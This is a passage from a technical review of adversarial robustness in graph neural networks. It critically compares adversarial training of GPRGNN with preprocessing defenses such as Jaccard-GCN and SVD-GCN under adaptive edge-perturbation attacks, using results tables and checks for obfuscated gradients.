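The 24.8-point advantage under attack comes from a different architecture, self-training and adversarial training together. The next table shows the percentage accuracy under LR-BCD at ε = 25% as each change is added. The model in the last row was trained with the same attack at ε = 20%.

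| | Citeseer | Cora | Cora-ML | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GCN | 45.3 | 47.9 | 48.5 | 52.8 |
| Ordinary GPRGNN | 50.8 | 61.7 | 57.1 | 54.0 |
| GPRGNN with self-training | 63.7 | 67.6 | 65.5 | 61.8 |
| GPRGNN with self-training and adversarial training | 70.1 | 70.0 | 74.4 | 74.7 |

On Citeseer, the self-trained GPRGNN already led the GCN by 18.4 points, so adversarial training contributed 6.4 points of the 24.8-point lead. On Cora, the lead grew only from 19.7 to 22.1 points. That 2.4-point gain is about six test papers per split, too few to show that adversarial training helped on this dataset. On Pubmed, adversarial training contributed 12.9 of the 21.9 points, and with almost 2,000 test papers, this is the most reliable of the four results.

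Adversarial training added more when the attacker had only a global budget. With PR-BCD in both training and testing, it added 6.7 points beyond self-training on Citeseer, 5.5 on Cora, 14.1 on Cora-ML and 18.0 on Pubmed. For GCN and APPNP, it added about one point on average.

Despite the gain, GPRGNN's accuracy on the clean graph changed little. Adding LR-BCD during training changed it by between −1.3 and +1.4 points compared with self-training alone.

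Gosch and colleagues report a fourfold improvement in robustness on Cora-ML, measured by the drop in accuracy after an attack. This roughly matches the figures above, where at ε = 25% the ordinary GCN lost 34.0 points and the adversarially trained GPRGNN lost 8.9. But a self-trained GPRGNN lost 19.1, so adversarial training accounts for about a twofold improvement.

Adversarial training also made GPRGNN more robust to an attack it had not trained against. On Citeseer, Gosch and colleagues trained the network against PR-BCD and tested it with PGD. At ε = 25%, its accuracy was 64.8%, compared with 57.6% for a GPRGNN without adversarial training and 46.4% for a GCN. But PGD is closely related to PR-BCD, so this is weak evidence of robustness to different kinds of attack, such as EvA.

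### Graphs with more mixed neighborhoods

Gosch and colleagues also ran tests on three graphs in which a node's neighbors are less informative about its class, or are related to it differently. WikiCS consists of Wikipedia articles on computer science and has more varied neighborhoods than the citation networks. The other two graphs are heterophilic, meaning that links often join nodes of different classes. One is Squirrel, the network of Wikipedia pages introduced earlier, with its duplicate nodes removed. The other is a synthetic two-class graph that uses the within-class and between-class link probabilities fitted to Cora but swaps them, so that about 81% of links join different classes.

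Each cell gives the percentage accuracy without an attack, followed by the accuracy under LR-BCD at ε = 25%.

| | Ordinary GCN | Ordinary GPRGNN | Adversarially trained GPRGNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiCS | 74.6 → 35.4 | 72.8 → 49.7 | 73.3 → 62.8 |
| Synthetic | 62.0 → 45.1 | 86.5 → 59.6 | 85.5 → 67.0 |
| Squirrel | 42.0 → 15.8 | 40.0 → 28.4 | 37.8 → 33.8 |

Adversarial training beat an ordinary GPRGNN by 5 to 13 points on all three datasets. There are no separate results for self-training, so its share of the 13-point gain on WikiCS is unknown. Under PR-BCD, the gain on WikiCS was only 4 points.

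In the synthetic graph, most of a node's neighbors belong to the other class, but a GCN still adds up their scores. GPRGNN can learn a negative coefficient $\gamma_1$, so that a link to a node of one class counts as evidence for the other class.

The synthetic graph's features have a separation of $K=1.5$, at which the best possible classifier that ignores all edges is about 77% accurate, and no edge attack can lower that figure. The adversarially trained GPRGNN fell to 67.0%, so it still relied on edges that did more harm than good under this attack. It could have ignored the edges by setting every coefficient except $\gamma_0$ to zero, but training did not produce those coefficients.

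### What adversarial training does to the coefficients

The mixing rounds sum to a single matrix, $T=\sum_k\gamma_kN^k$. Its entry $T_{uv}$ is the weight of node $v$'s scores in the prediction for node $u$. Gosch and colleagues drew this matrix for the Karate Club, a small social network of one club's members, with thicker lines for larger weights.

GPRGNN made almost no use of the friendships in the club after adversarial training with only a global budget, but it still used them when local budgets were added. This comparison is visual and uses a tiny graph, but the coefficients on Citeseer, Cora, Cora-ML and Pubmed followed a similar pattern.

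To compare coefficients across networks, Gosch and colleagues scaled their absolute values to sum to one and chose the sign so that $\gamma_0$ was positive. After training with a global budget, $\gamma_0$ and $\gamma_2$ stood out on the citation networks, $\gamma_4$ less so, and the coefficients for odd numbers of hops were close to zero. Their explanation is that a paper's scores can travel to a neighbor and back in two hops, so even numbers of hops mostly return information about the paper itself.

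That explanation fits a matrix without self-links better than the one GPRGNN uses. Suppose every paper has four neighbors and the graph has no short cycles. Then the entries of $N$ and $N^2$ distribute the weight as follows:

| | The paper itself | Direct neighbors | Papers two links away |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one round, $N$ | 20% | 80% | 0% |
| After two rounds, $N^2$ | 20% | 32% | 48% |

The paper's own share is the same after one round as after two, because $N$ links every paper to itself. The share of its direct neighbors changes, and these are the neighbors the attacker can most easily replace with false ones. Avoiding the first round therefore reduces the damage from a false link, but most of the reliance on the paper itself must come from $\gamma_0$.

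The coefficients after training with a global budget resemble those that Chien and colleagues, who introduced GPRGNN in 2021, found on graphs whose edges carry no information about the classes. The edges of a heavily attacked training graph likewise give the network no information about the classes.

### The same coefficients as a filter

Another way to read the coefficients uses the eigenvectors of $N$. If $N=V\Lambda V^\top$, then

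$$\sum_k\gamma_kN^k=V\,g(\Lambda)\,V^\top,\qquad g(\lambda)=\sum_k\gamma_k\lambda^k .$$

Each eigenvector assigns a score to every node in the graph, and the diffusion multiplies the eigenvector by $g(\lambda)$. An eigenvector has a low frequency when linked nodes have similar scores and a high frequency when their scores are very different.

If the graph has only two papers, linked to each other, all four entries of $N$ are 1/2. Its two patterns are the average of the two scores, with $\lambda=1$, and their difference, with $\lambda=0$. Coefficients $\gamma_0=0.2$ and $\gamma_1=0.8$ leave the average unchanged and shrink the difference to a fifth of its size. This is a low-pass filter, which makes the scores of linked papers more alike. Coefficients $\gamma_0=1$ and $\gamma_1=-0.5$ halve the average and leave the difference unchanged, which is a high-pass filter.

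Ordinary training on the citation networks produced low-pass filters. On Citeseer, Cora and Cora-ML, adversarial training with a global budget produced high-pass filters instead. With local budgets, the filters were still broadly low-pass but let through more of the spectrum.

A high-pass filter makes sense when a graph is full of false links. In the one-hop example with four inserted neighbors, the neighbors' average was −1/3. If the paper itself has a weight of 1 and its neighbors' average has a weight of −0.3, the score becomes +1.1, so the false links raise the score for the correct class. On the clean graph, the same weights give +0.7, so the genuine links lower it. This could explain why the filter flipped, but Gosch and colleagues did not test it.

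They point out a conflict with theory. Gama and colleagues (2020) tied a network's stability to filters that change little at high frequencies, but the filters learned with local budgets move away from that condition. This may be because such stability results concern small changes to the graph, whereas an attacker makes large changes in a few places.

### Does using the edges pay off?

Gosch and colleagues conclude from the coefficients that training with local budgets is preferable, because the network stays robust while still using the graph. The accuracy figures support this less clearly. The table compares GPRGNNs trained with the two attacks.

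| GPRGNN | Citeseer | Cora | Cora-ML | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained against LR-BCD, no attack | 73.7 | 82.5 | 83.3 | 80.5 |
| Trained against PR-BCD, no attack | 72.6 | 79.9 | 82.5 | 80.4 |
| Trained against LR-BCD, under LR-BCD at ε = 25% | 70.1 | 70.0 | 74.4 | 74.7 |
| Trained against PR-BCD, under LR-BCD at ε = 25% | 68.5 | 72.1 | 76.7 | 76.3 |

Training with local budgets gave 0.1 to 2.6 points higher accuracy on the clean graph than training without them. But on three of the four datasets, the network trained without local budgets was about two points more accurate under the locally limited attack. Gosch and colleagues write that each network is more robust against the kind of attack used in its training. They cite Citeseer, but it is the only one of the four datasets where this holds for both attacks.

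The network trained with only a global budget also made some use of the edges. On Cora, its accuracy fell from 79.9% to 66.3% under PR-BCD at ε = 25%, which could not have happened if the edges had no effect.

Self-training is a likely reason that reducing the edge weights hurt performance so little. The pseudo-labels give the MLP a target for nearly every paper in the training graph, so it learns to recognize topics from words far better than it could from 20 papers per topic. With a good MLP, the network depends less on neighboring papers. Repeating the comparison without self-training would test this explanation.

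### OGB arXiv, without pseudo-labels

OGB arXiv comes closer to such a test, because self-training does not apply there. Gosch and colleagues trained GPRGNN on it with a budget of 5%. The table gives percentage accuracies.

| GPRGNN training | No attack | LR-BCD, 2% | LR-BCD, 5% | LR-BCD, 10% | PR-BCD, 2% | PR-BCD, 5% | PR-BCD, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.9 | 60.7 | 54.6 | 52.3 | 61.0 | 54.0 | 50.3 |
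| Against LR-BCD | 70.9 | 61.1 | 55.9 | 53.5 | 59.8 | 53.4 | 48.4 |
| Against PR-BCD | 70.3 | 60.6 | 55.5 | 52.7 | 59.6 | 52.0 | 44.4 |

Adversarial training with LR-BCD raised accuracy under that attack by 0.4 to 1.3 points but lowered accuracy on the clean graph by one point. Under PR-BCD, the ordinarily trained network was the most accurate at every budget in the table. Training against PR-BCD gave the lowest accuracy, with 44.4% at a budget of 10%, compared with 50.3% after ordinary training.

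The mismatch between a training budget of 5% and a test budget of 10% cannot fully explain this, because the network trained against PR-BCD was also two points worse than the ordinary one at a test budget of 5%. The short training attack may be part of the reason. On a graph with billions of possible edges, its 20 steps may produce examples very different from those of the much longer test attack.

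The MLP also has fewer weights relative to the number of papers. On OGB arXiv, it has 128 features per paper and 256 hidden units, or about 43,000 weights for 169,343 papers. On Cora, it had more than twice as many weights for fewer than 3,000 papers. A network on OGB arXiv is therefore less able to compensate for unreliable edges by recognizing papers from their features.

Gosch and colleagues offer the structure of this graph as a different explanation. They note that even budgets of 1% or 2% allow many false edges and do considerable damage, and that fixed diffusion can have an advantage at large budgets. At a 10% budget, an APPNP trained against LR-BCD reached 54.0% accuracy under that attack, slightly above GPRGNN's 53.5%. Adversarial training had also improved APPNP's accuracy by 5.6 points, compared with 1.2 for GPRGNN.

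They nevertheless describe the experiment as a success for GPRGNN, based on a separate comparison with a training budget of 10%. In that comparison, the LR-BCD attacker had to change twice as many edges to push the adversarially trained GPRGNN's accuracy below an MLP's as it did for an ordinary GPRGNN.

The experiment shows that the method is practical on a large graph. Each round takes about ten seconds on one V100 graphics processor, so the maximum of 3,000 rounds takes a little over eight hours.

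### Does flexibility explain the gain?

Gosch and colleagues attribute the poor results of earlier adversarial training partly to architectures that could not adjust how they pass information between nodes. The best evidence for this is the comparison between APPNP and GPRGNN, which differ mainly in whether their diffusion coefficients are learned. Training and testing used the same attack, PR-BCD, for both networks, and the figures are for ε = 25%.

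| | Citeseer | Cora | Cora-ML | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPNP, self-training | 43.9 | 51.2 | 45.7 | 45.3 |
| APPNP, self-training and adversarial training | 44.5 | 51.4 | 46.6 | 48.4 |
| GPRGNN, self-training | 57.6 | 60.8 | 54.9 | 50.8 |
| GPRGNN, self-training and adversarial training | 64.3 | 66.3 | 69.0 | 68.8 |

GPRGNN led by 5 to 14 points without adversarial training and by 15 to 22 points with it, so the learned coefficients helped even when they were not trained for robustness.

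The comparison lacks a control with better fixed coefficients. APPNP sets $\gamma_0$ to only 0.1, a poor choice against an attacker who inserts edges. An APPNP with a higher $\alpha$, or one with fixed coefficients copied from a robust GPRGNN, might do almost as well as a GPRGNN that learns them. If so, the gain would come from having suitable coefficients, and learning would only be a convenient way to find them.

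How easily training finds a robust solution seems to matter as much as whether the architecture allows one. ChebNetII can represent nearly the same filters as GPRGNN, but its accuracy in the same test was 6 to 16 points lower, at 57.8% on Citeseer, 51.7% on Cora and 53.1% on Cora-ML. When trained against LR-BCD on Cora, it averaged only 73.2% on the clean graph, and its difference from the GCN had a standard error of almost 10 points, so training probably failed on at least one of the three splits. GAT can assign a different weight to every link, which gives it far more freedom than eleven coefficients would, but it was also less robust than GPRGNN on all four datasets.

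### Graph transformers

A study of a different kind of network also supports the flexibility argument. Foth and colleagues, whose work on graph transformers appeared in its final form in September 2025, trained a model called Graphormer against attacks and compared it with a GCN. In Graphormer, every node can attend to every other node. The attention that node $i$ pays to node $j$ is

$$\alpha_{ij}=\operatorname{softmax}_j\big(w_{ij}+b_{\text{spd}(i,j)}\big),$$

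where $w_{ij}$ depends on the contents of the two nodes and $\text{spd}(i,j)$ is the length of the shortest path between them. The model learns one number $b$ for each distance. These numbers play a similar role to GPRGNN's coefficients, but Graphormer can also judge each node by its content.

The task was to recognize fake news from how it spreads. Each graph is a tree of retweets, and the network classifies the whole tree. The attacker cannot change the original tree but can attach users from other trees, as if they had also retweeted the story. The two datasets were politifact, with 314 trees of political news, and gossipcop, with 5,464 trees of celebrity news.

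With a budget of 10% of the edges, the strongest version of the attack lowered an ordinary Graphormer's accuracy from 98% to 38% on gossipcop and from 92% to 66.5% on politifact. Attaching users at random lowered it to 61.5% on gossipcop and 85% on politifact. Each figure is an average over four attack runs on the same 50 test trees, so it could be off by several points.

Foth and colleagues adapted the "free" adversarial training method from image classification. They replayed each batch of trees four to six times, with one attack step and one weight update per replay. The attack continued from where it stopped in the previous replay, so it became stronger without many steps before every update. Each weight update used a sampled graph with whole edges instead of fractional ones.

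The method is still slow. For a batch of $B$ trees, it requires at least $2B$ times as many model evaluations as ordinary training, because the attack handles the trees one at a time. Many graph transformers also have to recompute distances or eigenvectors whenever the attack changes an edge.

The GCN barely benefited from this training. Graphormer became much more robust and clearly overtook the adversarially trained GCN on both datasets. Foth and colleagues present the results as curves for training budgets of 5% to 15% and describe Graphormer's lead as large. They conclude that learning which nodes to attend to has a similar effect to GPRGNN's learnable filter.

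Network size is unlikely to explain the difference. On politifact, the GCN had two layers of 473 units and Graphormer had six layers of 40, so the GCN probably had more parameters. The two models also combine the nodes of a tree differently. The GCN sums or averages all of them, so every attached user directly affects the result. Graphormer collects the information in a virtual node, which can learn to give suspicious users little weight. This step alone could explain part of Graphormer's advantage. Testing a GCN with an attention-based final step would show how much.

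The evidence from graph transformers also concerns a different task from the rest of the literature on adversarial training for GNNs, since it involves classifying whole trees with added users rather than papers with false citations. Foth and colleagues attacked five graph transformers on node classification, but they report adversarial training only for the fake-news task.

### Robust diffusion without a training attack

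A network can also become more robust without learning its diffusion coefficients. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Graph Adversarial Diffusion Convolution*, put the attacker into the mathematical problem from which they derive the diffusion. The starting point is a method for removing noise from the feature matrix $X$:

$$\min_F\ \lVert F-X\rVert_F^2+\lambda\,\operatorname{tr}(F^\top LF).$$

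The first term keeps the cleaned features $F$ close to $X$. The second penalizes differences between linked nodes, where $L=I-N$ is the normalized Laplacian. Liu and colleagues assume an attacker who replaces $L$ with $L+\delta$, choosing $\delta$ to maximize this penalty subject to $\lVert\delta\rVert_F\le\varepsilon$. The budget $\varepsilon$ limits the size of the matrix $\delta$, not the share of edges changed.

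The worst $\delta$ has a simple formula. The penalty grows by the inner product of $\delta$ and $FF^\top$, which is largest when the two point in the same direction:

$$\delta=\varepsilon\,\frac{FF^\top}{\lVert FF^\top\rVert_F}.$$

There is thus no need for an attack with many gradient steps. Replacing $F$ with $X$ as an approximation, Liu and colleagues arrive at a diffusion with fixed coefficients like APPNP's, but with a new matrix in place of $N$:

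$$T=N-\varepsilon\,\frac{XX^\top}{\lVert XX^\top\rVert_F}.$$

They compute the diffused features once and then train an ordinary classifier on them.

This matrix lowers the weight between nodes with similar features, as the imagined attacker would. Defending against edge attacks requires the opposite, because false links usually join dissimilar papers. Liu and colleagues therefore let $\varepsilon$ grow without limit, so that only the second term matters, and reverse that term's sign. In the resulting matrix, the weight of each existing link is the cosine similarity between the features of its two nodes.

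Because the sign is reversed, the final rule does not solve the min-max problem, in which an attacker chooses the worst graph. It is still a sensible way to give less weight to suspicious links. It belongs with defenses that clean or reweight the graph by feature similarity, such as GNNGuard, which Liu and colleagues name as an inspiration.

Under adaptive attacks that could change 1,000 edges, about a fifth of all edges in Cora, the method had an evasion accuracy of 72.0% on Cora and 72.9% on Citeseer, compared with 59.7% and 62.8% for a GCN. These figures come from a single run, but they suggest that a model with fixed coefficients can have high robust accuracy if the weights of individual links depend on the features, which GPRGNN's eleven coefficients cannot use.

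## Adversarial training and preprocessing defenses under adaptive attack

A preprocessing defense that deletes edges between dissimilar papers applies the same rule whatever the attacker does, whereas adversarial training fits the network's weights to attacks. Two studies suggest that adversarial training holds up better against an attacker who knows the defense, but neither tested both approaches. Mujkanovic and colleagues broke preprocessing defenses with adaptive attacks, and Gosch and colleagues tested adversarially trained networks.

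### Seven defenses out of 49

Mujkanovic and colleagues surveyed 49 published defenses and sorted them by how they work. Before running any experiments, they picked seven to attack, usually the most cited in each category.

Two of the seven defenses preprocess the graph and then train an ordinary GCN on the result. Jaccard-GCN deletes edges between nodes whose features overlap too little. SVD-GCN replaces the adjacency matrix with a low-rank approximation, which keeps the graph's broad patterns and discards fine detail. The other five are ProGNN, which learns a new adjacency matrix together with the weights; GRAND, which trains on randomly altered features; and the modified architectures GNNGuard, RobustGCN and Soft Median GDC.

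In the non-adaptive tests, the attacker computed edge changes on an ordinary GCN and applied them to the defended network. The table lists the four settings and the budgets used in the main comparison on the Cora ML graph.

| Setting | Budget | Non-adaptive attack | Adaptive attacks | SVD-GCN's accuracy under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All test nodes, evasion | 5% of all edges | Strongest of several attacks on a GCN | PGD and a one-step gradient attack | 9% |
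| All test nodes, poisoning | 2.5% of all edges | Strongest of several attacks on a GCN | Evasion attacks reused, Metattack, PGD through the training process | 24% |
| Single nodes, evasion | As many changes as the node has neighbors | Nettack | Nettack, PGD, one-step gradient attack, trying every nearby flip | Charted only |
| Single nodes, poisoning | As many changes as the node has neighbors | Nettack | Evasion attacks reused | Charted only |

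Random guessing among seven classes would be right about 14% of the time, so at 9% the attacker was steering SVD-GCN towards wrong answers. Mujkanovic and colleagues show the results for Jaccard-GCN, and for non-adaptive attacks on either filter, only in charts without printed percentages. They report that almost half of the seven defenses did worse than an undefended GCN, and that most of the rest made no meaningful difference. They name only GRAND and Soft Median GDC as keeping some robustness, with smaller gains than the original papers had claimed.

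To summarize each defense in one number, they measured the area under its curve of accuracy against attack budget. For attacks on all test nodes, they counted only the area above an MLP's accuracy, since below that level a defender would do better by discarding the graph and using the MLP. Adaptive attacks reduced this area by 40% on average, a statistically significant reduction in 85% of cases.

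Poor tuning does not explain the failures, because Mujkanovic and colleagues tuned each defense and the GCN to be as robust as possible without losing clean accuracy. Their evasion tests were also transductive, which should have favored the defenses.

### Why a fixed filter fails

Let $g$ be the filter and $f$ the network behind it. An attacker who knows both solves

$$\max_{\tilde A\in\Phi(A)}\ \ell\big(f(g(\tilde A),X),y\big).$$

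Suppose the filter checks each edge separately and the attacker adds only edges that pass. Then $g(A+\delta)=g(A)+\delta$, so the filter removes none of the added edges. The attack is then the same as one on an ordinary GCN, except that the attacker has fewer node pairs to choose from.

That restriction matters only if the filter removes nearly all the harmful links. If a paper could be linked to 2,000 papers on other topics and the filter would reject 95% of those links, the attacker would still have 100 to choose from and might need only two.

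Jaccard-GCN's filter was loose, deleting an edge only if the two papers it joined had no word in common. Mujkanovic and colleagues list a threshold of zero for the Jaccard coefficient, which is the number of words two papers share divided by the number of words that occur in at least one of them. If two papers have 20 words each and share one, their coefficient is 1/39, so the filter keeps a false link between them.

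Gradient attacks on Jaccard-GCN needed no modification, because the gradient is zero for any edge that the filter would delete. Nettack only needed those edges removed from its list of candidates. A first working attack took about half an hour to develop. The node pairs it changed belonged to the same class about as often as in attacks on an undefended GCN, so the filter had not forced the attacker to choose less harmful links.

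A similar filter failed on OGB arXiv, where Mujkanovic and colleagues used cosine similarity instead because the features are continuous. The filtered GCN had some robustness to a non-adaptive attack but did slightly worse than an unfiltered GCN under an adaptive attack. That experiment used a single random seed.

SVD-GCN took longer, about three days, because its filter treats the graph as a whole and has unstable gradients. The attack replaces the filter with an approximation,

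$$\operatorname{LRA}(A+\delta)\approx\operatorname{LRA}(A)+\delta\circ W,\qquad W_{ij}=\tfrac12(P_{ii}+P_{jj}),$$

where LRA is the low-rank approximation and $P$ projects onto the $r$ eigenvectors that the filter keeps. $W_{ij}$ estimates how much of a new edge between $i$ and $j$ survives the filter.

The diagonal entries of $P$ sum to $r$. With $r=50$ and 2,485 nodes, the average entry is 0.02, so a typical false edge would lose about 98% of its weight. But the kept eigenvectors are concentrated on a few nodes, most of which probably have high degree. If two such nodes have entries of 0.9, a false edge between them keeps 90% of its weight. The adaptive attacks did connect nodes of very high degree. An attack computed on a GCN does not specifically favor these nodes, so it spends much of its budget on edges that lose most of their weight.

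Both filters came from studying the edges that earlier attacks had added. SVD-GCN discards the fine detail of the adjacency matrix because Nettack mainly disturbs that detail. The adaptive attack puts more of its changes into the broad patterns, which SVD-GCN keeps. Mujkanovic and colleagues also published their altered graphs as a minimum test for new defenses. They warn that SVD-GCN would partly pass this test without the graphs made to attack it.

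Making the filter stricter by raising its threshold also deletes genuine citations between papers that use different words, and a filter that only deletes edges cannot restore edges the attacker has removed.

Adversarial training avoids part of this problem because it attacks the network's current weights in every round. If the network starts to rely on one property of false edges, the next training attack can exploit that. This is a reason to expect adversarial training to do better than a fixed filter, but only to the extent that the training attack finds the harmful edges, and this still needs testing.

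### Why adversarial training was not among the seven

The survey's category for robust training lists ten works, including both papers by Xu and colleagues. Mujkanovic and colleagues tested none of them and give three reasons in an appendix:

- **Poisoning removes the clean graph.** Adversarial training needs a clean graph to start from. After a poisoning attack, the developer would train the network to keep its predictions stable around the altered graph, which might even reinforce the attack.
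- **An adaptive poisoning attack would take too much computation.** The attacker would have to differentiate through the whole training process, including every attack inside it.
- **The method did not yet work for edges.** In their view, the gains reported so far came from additional techniques such as self-training, so adversarial training needed a paper of its own.

The training loop of Gosch and colleagues illustrates the computational argument. It runs for up to 3,000 rounds with 20 attack steps each, for a total of up to 60,000 inner steps, and a poisoning attack would have to differentiate through all of them for each of its own steps.

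However, the arguments about the clean graph and the computation apply only to poisoning. The study also left adversarial training out of its evasion tests, where the weights are fixed and an ordinary gradient attack is enough. The only argument that applies to these tests is the claim that the method was unsolved. For that claim, the appendix cites Xu and colleagues' 2019 paper and reports no experiment.

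Gosch and colleagues later ran the missing experiment, which separated self-training from adversarial training. Their proposed solution came from the same research group that had called the problem unsolved, as Simon Geisler and Stephan Günnemann coauthored both papers.

### Soft Median GDC and GRAND

Gosch and colleagues compared their networks with Soft Median GDC and GRAND, two defenses that had kept some robustness in the earlier study. Soft Median GDC changes how a GNN combines neighbors, and GRAND changes how a GNN trains. Neither is a graph-cleaning filter like Jaccard or SVD.

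Soft Median GDC gives a neighbor less weight the further its vector is from the median of the neighborhood. In a simplified version with one score per paper, suppose three true neighbors score +1 and a false one scores −1. The plain average is +0.5. The median is +1, and if weights shrink as $e^{-\text{distance}}$, the false neighbor gets 0.14 times the weight of a true one, which raises the average to +0.91. The method works well until false neighbors outnumber true ones. With two true neighbors and three false ones, the median itself moves to −1 and the result is −0.83, worse than the plain average of −0.2.

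The table gives each network's accuracy in percent on unseen test papers after a PR-BCD attack computed for that network at ε = 25%. "Trained" means self-training plus adversarial training against PR-BCD.

| Network | Citeseer | Cora | Cora-ML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GCN | 38.0 | 44.1 | 38.0 |
| Trained GCN | 43.8 | 49.1 | 44.7 |
| Soft Median GDC | 52.6 | 54.5 | 55.4 |
| GPRGNN, self-training only | 57.6 | 60.8 | 54.9 |
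| Trained GPRGNN | 64.3 | 66.3 | 69.0 |

On Citeseer, Soft Median GDC was 14.6 points more accurate than the ordinary GCN, and the adversarially trained GPRGNN was 26.3 points more accurate. Gosch and colleagues conclude that adversarial training is a state-of-the-art defense. The table supports a narrower claim, because an adversarially trained GCN was 5 to 11 points less accurate than Soft Median GDC.

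Soft Median GDC also had no pseudo-labels. On Citeseer, a GPRGNN with self-training alone led it by 5.0 points, and adversarial training added another 6.7. On Cora-ML, the self-trained GPRGNN and Soft Median GDC were about equal, so the lead there came from adversarial training. A Soft Median GDC with self-training would be a fairer baseline.

The attack on Soft Median GDC may also have been too weak. Before its final averaging, this network keeps only each node's 64 strongest links, so links outside that selection get no useful gradient. Gosch and colleagues note that this step was the only part of the network their attack could not differentiate. Mujkanovic and colleagues recommend switching it off while searching for harmful edges. They also had to start PGD from a successful attack on a GCN. If PR-BCD missed harmful edges for these reasons, Soft Median GDC's true accuracy would be lower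 and GPRGNN's lead larger.

GRAND randomly blanks out the features of some papers, spreads the remaining features through the graph, and trains an MLP to give similar predictions across several such random versions. In a separate comparison on Citeseer, under LR-BCD at ε = 25%, GRAND kept about 60% accuracy and an adversarially trained GPRGNN about 65%. A five-point difference over three small test sets is modest evidence that the GPRGNN is more robust. The ordinary GCN scored 41.7% in this comparison and 45.3% in the main one, so figures from the two are not directly comparable.

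GRAND's earlier success should also be read with caution. Mujkanovic and colleagues found it a good choice on Citeseer but weaker on the graph they call Cora ML. In their formulation of its loss, the term that encourages consistent predictions covers every node, including unlabeled ones. In a transductive evasion test, that term would train the network to give stable predictions for test papers while their clean edges are still available.

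### Why the two studies cannot be combined

It is tempting to set SVD-GCN's 9% beside the trained GPRGNN's 69.0% on Cora-ML and credit adversarial training with the 60-point difference. The experiments differed in almost every respect:

| | Mujkanovic and colleagues | Gosch and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Test nodes | Present during training | Absent from training |
| Split | 10% training, 10% validation, 80% test; five splits | 20 training and 20 validation nodes per class, 10% test, rest unlabeled; three splits |
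| Global budget | Up to 15% of all edges | Up to 25% of the edges at the test nodes |
| Local budget | None in attacks on all test nodes | None for PR-BCD; half of each node's neighbors for LR-BCD, a quarter on OGB arXiv |
| Evasion attack | PGD and a one-step gradient attack, adapted to each defense | PR-BCD or LR-BCD, computed on each network; PGD and DICE as extra checks |
| Datasets | "Cora ML" and Citeseer; one filter on OGB arXiv | Citeseer, Cora, Cora-ML, Pubmed, OGB arXiv, WikiCS, Squirrel and synthetic graphs |

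Even the name Cora-ML refers to two different graphs. The one that Mujkanovic and colleagues label Cora ML has 2,485 nodes and 1,433 features, which matches the largest connected component of Cora. The Cora-ML graph described earlier has 2,810 nodes and 2,879 features.

The studies appear to have used the same Citeseer graph, but their training set sizes and budgets differ. Mujkanovic and colleagues had about 211 labeled training papers, and Gosch and colleagues had 120. In Mujkanovic and colleagues' study, a budget of 5% of all edges allows 183 changes for 1,688 test papers, or about 0.11 per paper. In Gosch and colleagues' study, ε = 25% allows about 91 changes for 211 test papers, or 0.43 per paper. As a share of the edges at the test papers, Mujkanovic and colleagues' 5% budget is about 6%, and even their largest budget of 15% is about 19%.

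Subtracting each study's own GCN result would remove some of these differences, but not the effects of the budget and the attack. The two GCNs also differ, because Mujkanovic and colleagues tuned theirs for robustness.

SVD-GCN is very likely a weaker defense than adversarial training combined with self-training, since it did far worse than an undefended GCN and the combination usually did better. The ranking of Jaccard-GCN is less clear. Its filter gave an ordinary GCN little protection, but adversarial training added only about one point to a self-trained GCN, and GPRGNN produced the large gains. None of these studies put a Jaccard filter in front of a self-trained GPRGNN.

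Recent papers come closer to a direct comparison. *Self-supervised Adversarial Purification for Graph Neural Networks* introduces GPR-GAE, a separate network that learns to clean the graph before classification, and compares it with networks trained against PR-BCD at ε = 20%, using adaptive PR-BCD attacks with budgets of 10%, 25% and 50%. But GPR-GAE is a trained model, and the paper tests the fixed-rule defenses Jaccard-GCN and SVD-GCN only with attacks transferred from an ordinary GCN. The stated reason is that their cleaning steps are not differentiable and each would need its own attack, though Mujkanovic and colleagues had already built attacks for both.

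*Let Prompts Bridge Defense Knowledge* (2026) presents another learned cleaning method, ProGAP, and compares it with eight defenses under three non-adaptive attacks. It also tests ProGAP against an adaptive greedy attack. Ngo and colleagues benchmarked eight defended networks against attacks on single nodes in a transductive setting. They found RobustGCN the least robust, with average attack success of 28.8% for one edge change and 55.6% for five.

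A limited search for work from 2024 to 2026 found no experiment that tests fixed filters and adversarial training under the same adaptive attack on the same inductive split. One may exist, but for now the claim that adversarial training was more robust than preprocessing is an inference from separate studies.

### Does adversarial training only hide the gradients?

A network with unstable predictions can still resist a gradient attack if its gradients are useless to the attacker. Athalye and colleagues called this problem obfuscated gradients and found it in the seven image defenses they broke. Adversarial training can also produce it, because weights that make the short attack used in training fail also lower the training loss.

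The tanh margin loss shows how this could happen. Suppose a correctly classified node has a margin of −0.5, where the slope of the loss is 0.79. If training multiplies all the network's scores by ten, every prediction stays the same, but the margin becomes −5 and the slope falls to 0.00018. The scores are now ten times more sensitive to changes in the edges, but the gradient of the loss with respect to the edges is still more than 400 times smaller. A gradient attack could stall even though the node is exactly as easy to misclassify as before.

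The results contain several checks against such an effect:

- **A longer attack.** The test attack ran for at least 400 steps, against 20 in training. A network that had merely learned to stop the 20-step version should have lost much more of its accuracy. Accuracy plotted against the number of steps would show whether 400 was enough.
- **PGD.** On Citeseer at ε = 25%, the GPRGNN trained against PR-BCD did about as well under PGD as under PR-BCD. But the two attacks are close relatives, so hidden gradients would weaken both.
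- **DICE.** This attack needs no gradients. It lowered the same GPRGNN's accuracy only from 73.7% to 73.1%. If it had done more damage than PR-BCD, that would have been a clear warning. However, it lowered an ordinary GCN's accuracy by less than five points, so passing this test means little.

Comparing PR-BCD with LR-BCD is another way to check the attack's gradients. PR-BCD is less constrained, but as noted earlier, it did less damage than LR-BCD to some adversarially trained GATs. On GPRGNN trained with PR-BCD, the PR-BCD attack did more damage than LR-BCD in all twelve combinations of four citation networks and three budgets. Its gradients on GPRGNN were therefore useful enough for it to benefit from the looser constraints, although this does not show that it found the worst graph.

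The most informative test is an attack that uses no gradients and searches well. Akhondzadeh and colleagues ran such an attack, EvA, against networks adversarially trained at a budget of 20%, again with unseen test nodes. EvA beats earlier attacks on average, which is a good reason to treat the trained GPRGNN's 64.3% on Citeseer as an upper bound. Repeating PR-BCD with the plain margin, whose slope never shrinks, would test the scaling problem directly.

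### What the smoothing certificates guarantee

Certificates do not rely on gradients because they do not depend on any attack. The sparse-smoothing certificate used by Gosch and colleagues only counts how often the model predicts each class on random variants of the graph.

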